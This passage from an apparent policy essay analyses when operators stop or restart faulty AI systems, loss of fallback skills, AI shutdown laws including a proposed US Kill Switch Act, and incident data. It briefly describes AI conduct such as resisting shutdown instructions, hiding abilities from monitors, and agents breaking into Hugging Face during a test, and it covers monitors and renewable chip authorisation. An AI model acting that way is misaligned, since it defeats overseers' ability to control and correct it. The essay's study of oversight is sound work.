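| Units per hour | Operator | Clinics | Patients with no alternative | Bystanders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running with the fault | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Stopping | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Suppose running a production line in a degraded state causes 10 units of harm an hour, and stopping it costs 6. Stopping is right, because it saves 4 units an hour overall. But the company bears only 20 percent of the harm from running, or 2 units, and half the cost of stopping, or 3 units, so it keeps the line on.

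The opposite mistake is to stop a system that should keep running. Suppose another company's phone line has a fault that books appointments twice, and the company's contract makes it pay for every empty slot. The fault does 4 units of harm an hour, all of it to the company. Stopping would do 8 units of harm an hour, of which the company would bear a tenth. The company compares 4 with 0.8 and stops, which spares it 3.2 units an hour but does 7.2 units of harm to everyone else.

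An operator that bears a fraction a of the harm H and a fraction b of the stopping cost S stops when a × H is greater than b × S. It should stop when H is greater than S. The two rules give the same result whenever a and b are equal, even if both are small. An operator that bears 5 percent of both the harm and the stopping cost therefore makes the same choice as one that bears all of both, although it has less reason to look for faults.

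When users can't easily see that a system is degraded, its operator has an incentive to keep it running for too long. Users notice an outage at once and blame the operator, but they may never trace a wrong answer to a fault, so the operator bears little of the harm from wrong answers. A robotaxi company tends to have the opposite incentive, to stop its cars too readily, because a crash costs it a lot and a blocked street costs it little.

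### How dependence raises the cost of stopping

Stopping an AI system is least disruptive soon after an operator introduces it, while the people who used to do the work are still there. Later, some of them leave, nobody replaces them, and the rest get out of practice.

In the triage example, the hospital's staff could sort 600 of 1,000 daily cases with a 2 percent error rate. Suppose that each year this capacity shrinks by a fifth and their error rate rises by half a percentage point. An error still counts as a loss of 50 units and an unserved case as a loss of 3, and the tool still has the fault that gives it a 4 percent error rate.

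| Years since the tool arrived | Cases staff can take | Staff error rate | Full stop, per day | Split, per day | Carry on, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 2% | 1,800 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 384 | 3% | 2,424 | 1,808 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 246 | 4% | 2,754 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

After two years, a full stop is worse than letting the faulty tool handle every case. After four, the staff make as many mistakes as the tool, so handing cases to them no longer reduces mistakes. By then the hospital has no better option than to keep using the tool, even though the fault is as bad as it was at the start.

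Keeping the staff at their original number and skill would save 600 units on each day of such a fault. If the hospital expects 20 of these days a year, it can justify spending up to 12,000 units a year on practice and spare capacity. Most of that saving goes to patients, though, so a hospital that looks only at its own budget will spend too little.

Some evidence suggests that skills can fade within months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4 percent of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. This is close to a direct test of a fallback, since the same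 doctors had to work without the tool. But patients weren't assigned at random, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. The study also doesn't show whether practice would restore the skill.

Paying users can lose their fallbacks too, as companies that had built software on Claude Fable 5 may have found when it was unavailable for 19 days. Suppose switching to another provider's model takes ten days without preparation and one day if engineers have rehearsed it, and each day of outage costs as much as ten days of an engineer's work. Having one engineer rehearse for a day every quarter takes four engineer-days a year and saves the equivalent of 90 in each withdrawal. Rehearsing is worthwhile if the company expects to lose a model more than once in about 22 years.

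Dependence also affects who can tell that something is wrong. Perez points out that airlines do not build their own aircraft but kept maintenance and engineering departments that could challenge the manufacturer. But a bank or hospital that uses a hosted AI model cannot inspect it and has to rely largely on the provider's account.

### Existing duties to stop and to stay robust

The European Union's AI Act requires a way to stop high-risk systems, such as those that affect access to education or jobs. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt "in a safe state", a term the Act does not define.

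Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but the Act lets them choose the method. A provider could therefore fit a working stop button to a system that has no fallback.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law came into force six days earlier. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and August 2, 2028, for AI embedded in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. These sections also contain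 Article 26(5), which requires a deployer (an organisation that uses the system) to suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for mechanisms to be "in place and applied" to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or results do not fit its intended use (item Manage 2.4). It also calls for the organisation to assign responsibility for these mechanisms. An organisation that follows this advice knows who is responsible for shutting the system down, but the framework is voluntary and cannot be used to force a shutdown.

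In South Korea, Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" when it is necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The developer, user or service provider who receives the request must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the science minister may only recommend that companies prepare for such a shutdown, so a company could receive a binding request that it has no way to carry out. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government would work in an emergency.

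Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. The authorities can also demand a suspension.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

No American AI law gives an authority the power to halt a running system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, that would create that power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned the company offering them at least $500 million in the previous year.

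The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary could order any of these after determining that a covered incident had occurred. Such incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- concealment of the system's abilities or actions from a monitor
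- pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

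The bill takes some account of the harm that stopping a system can cause. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down or moving the work that depends on it to a backup. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Lieu contrasts this with the June export order that took Fable 5 offline, when the government had "no defined risk thresholds, no graduated options".

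The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model, but the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The bill also does not let the Secretary act before an incident, even when one is clearly about to happen.

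The fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from the system would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. The threat of court action by the Attorney General may therefore matter more than the fine to the largest companies.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, or its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, but that President Trump threatened before the election to veto their legislation. AI is one of the few subjects both parties might agree on.

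Company staff may have to act long before an official could. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI now has an AI monitor that alerts staff to dangerous behaviour by its agents. The staff must pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Pausing when in doubt is a good default when a pause does little harm, but an agent that deletes 5,000 customer records a second could delete nine million before the deadline. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

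### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez examined how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Perez used 80 incidents to develop the method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. For each one, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez decided some of the disputed cases personally and settled the rest by rules fixed in advance.

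AI turned out to be incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
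| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical stop | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez found that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. Missing technology was the more common obstacle in incidents involving autonomous systems such as vehicles and robots (30 of 35) and in those involving physical harm (51 of 64).

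The 80 percent figure does not show that operators stop their systems too rarely. The database collects things that went wrong, so it mostly leaves out dangers that a quick stop averted, and it has no matching list of harmful outages. Judging whether a stop would have been right also requires knowing what would have been lost by stopping, which Perez did not measure.

The finding about missing authority is less reliable than the count of stops. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent. They classified no incident as impossible to stop, which suggests a loose standard for feasibility. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed and found that five needed correcting.

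The result also depends heavily on a coding rule that classified harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, although Perez accepts that reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the share of missing authority would fall from 80 to 41 percent. The result for physical harm and autonomous systems depends much less on this rule, but it rests on fewer incidents and on classifications that the models agreed on less often.

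### Seven binding instruments out of forty

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean acts and Vietnam's law. Of these, only the EU's act, Vietnam's law and the older Korean act provide a way to stop a system while it is running. The other four apply to a service or its use. California's act, for example, requires a provider to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content.

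The count depends on which laws are included in the forty. Perez includes 13 similar state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Counting those 13 as one law would change the result to seven out of 28. The survey also leaves out laws on vehicles and other older fields, which can grant strong powers. For instance, California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit in 2021.

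For AI agents, the more serious gap is that these laws are written as if a system could be stopped in only one place. Perez lists six places: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different firms may control them. If a cloud company shuts down the program's server, somebody can start the program elsewhere. If the model's provider cuts off the program's access to the model, commands already sent may still take effect.

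Under the EU's AI Act, the company legally required to act may be unable to. A company that puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system becomes its legal provider, even if the original firm still runs the model.

### Remedies and their drawbacks

Liability makes an operator bear more of the harm from running, and compensation for outages makes it bear more of the losses from stopping. If lawmakers adopt only one of these, it can make the operator's decision about whether to stop worse. The table shows how much harm per hour a fault must do before each of the two phone-line companies would stop.

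| Rule | First company stops above | Second company stops above |
|---|---|---|
| Original shares | 15 | 0.8 |
| Full liability for harm | 3 | 0.8 |
| Full compensation for outages | 30 | 8 |
| Both | 6 | 8 |
| The right point | 6 | 8 |

Full liability alone would make the first company shut down for faults that do half as much harm as the outage, while full compensation alone would make it keep running through faults that do five times as much harm as the outage. Only compensation helps the second company, which already pays for all the harm.

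Liability is hard to apply to hidden degradation. Suppose a fault raises a model's error rate from 5 to 9 percent. There is then a 44 percent chance that the fault caused any given error made while it lasted. Claimants in a civil court usually have to show that something is more likely than not, so nobody could win on that evidence alone, even though the fault caused almost half of the errors. If the rate rose to 11 percent, everyone with a wrong answer might win, including those who would have received one anyway. Courts could instead make the operator pay each claimant a share of the loss equal to the probability that the fault caused the error, but only if the operator has kept records that show when the fault began.

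Compensating users for outages gives them less reason to prepare. A clinic that expects to be fully compensated for every lost hour has little reason to train staff to answer the phones. If safety stops are exempt from compensation, operators could relabel ordinary breakdowns as safety stops, as they could if safety stops were left out of an uptime target.

Money is also a poor remedy for people with no alternative, because it arrives after they have missed treatment. Perez therefore proposes a duty of continuity for hospitals, banks and utilities. During an AI interruption, they would have to maintain a minimum service set for each sector, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or supplying water. American continuity rules for health care, banking and electricity require emergency and recovery plans, but not the capacity to provide the service without AI.

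The main objection to requiring a manual backup is cost. A hospital that must keep a full manual triage team may be unable to afford an AI tool that makes fewer mistakes on ordinary days. A low minimum for manual service avoids this but may leave many people unserved when the system is off. It seems reasonable to start with cases where delay does lasting harm, and to require regular practice, since a written plan alone would not keep triage staff skilled.

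Some fallbacks cost less than a second workforce. Perez suggests manual stop controls on equipment that an agent operates, offline copies of essential records, and a delay before certain irreversible actions, so that a person can still cancel a payment or recover a deleted file. These measures limit the damage but do not keep the service running. A delay can do harm in an emergency, so Perez would allow exceptions.

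Perez proposes shared emergency authority for cases where several firms control one agent. The agency that oversees a system could give orders to computing providers, model hosts and the operators of gateways that connect agents to tools. Each order would name the activity to be stopped, give reasons and expire after a short time unless the agency showed again that the order was necessary. The firms would need a joint plan beforehand. Voluntary cooperation has worked before, as when companies joined to contain the Conficker computer worm after 2008, but a participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

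This power creates new risks. An attacker could forge a stop order, so the firms need a way to verify orders. Officials also bear little of the harm from either an outage or a disaster. They may stop a system too readily if they expect more blame for a disaster than for an outage, or too late if they fear cutting off hospitals. These risks are smaller if officials must give reasons, orders expire and a court reviews them quickly, but a court can't undo an outage that has already happened.

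### Who may restart the system

The law covers restarting in much less detail than stopping. Perez found no legal instrument that sets out who may return a stopped AI system to service, or on what evidence. The Kill Switch bill has the same gap. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, which will probably pass before it has repaired anything, and 60 days to go to court. The Secretary could presumably lift the order later, but the bill sets no conditions that would require it.

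Leaving the restart decision to the operator brings back the problem of divided costs, so the first phone-line company would restart too early and the second too late. The operator's engineers usually know most about the fault, so their judgement is needed, but an independent person should also have to agree, as with a change to a shutdown threshold. If a public authority ordered the stop, that person should come from the authority. For a minor fault, such as one paused task, a second approval is not worth the delay, and the engineer on duty can decide.

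Somebody also has to decide what happens if nobody acts. When a stop order expires, the system may restart by default. Proposals for controllable AI chips do the opposite. Axios describes a 2024 design from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in which chips run only while their authorisation is valid, so the system stops if nobody renews the authorisation. A stop order that expires is better for a service that patients need and whose faults are limited. Authorisation that must be renewed is better for a system that may be evading control, because with an expiring stop order, a missed deadline would let the system restart.

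The evidence for a restart should cover the cause of the fault, the repair and a test. TechTarget, a technology trade publication, gives the example of a financial agent that misroutes payments and stays blocked until staff have restored the last good configuration and finished their investigation. Staff can sometimes restore an old version first and investigate afterwards. This works if an update caused the fault, but not if the inputs have changed, as they did for the sepsis model during the pandemic.

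In the triage example, the fault had raised the error rate from 1 to 4 percent. The hospital could test the repaired tool on 300 cases with known answers and restart it if it made no more than six errors. A tool that still had the fault would pass about 4 percent of the time, and a properly repaired one would fail about 3 percent of the time. The test has to reproduce the conditions in which the fault appeared, or a faulty tool may pass easily.

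Bringing the tool back gradually reduces the hospital's loss if the repair failed but increases it if the repair worked. If staff keep 600 cases for another day and the tool takes 400, the hospital loses 800 units when the repair worked and 1,400 when it failed. If the tool takes all 1,000 cases, the hospital loses 500 units when the repair worked and 2,000 when it failed. The gradual return is therefore better only if the chance of a failed repair is above one in three. If that chance was 50 percent before the test, passing the test lowers it to about 4 percent, so the hospital should bring the tool back fully and keep checking its answers.

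When an agent can delete data or make payments, a failed repair could do far more harm than a slow return. Its operator should therefore restore its permissions in the reverse of the order for withdrawing them, with deletion and payment last.

When capacity is short, people with no alternative should usually come first, since they lose most from waiting. They may also be least able to spot a wrong answer, so staff should check their cases. Access to Anthropic's models returned in a different order in the summer of 2026. Approved American organisations regained Mythos 5 five days before the public regained Fable 5. That order reflected whom the government trusted, which made sense for a security concern but would be wrong for a medical service.

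Whoever restarts the system also has to plan for the work that piled up. If the hospital left 400 cases a day unsorted for five days, 2,000 are waiting. If the repaired tool can sort 1,200 cases a day while 1,000 new ones arrive, it would need ten days to clear the backlog on its own. If the staff also keep sorting 600 cases a day, most urgent first, the backlog clears in two and a half days, and the hospital still has people in place if the fault returns.
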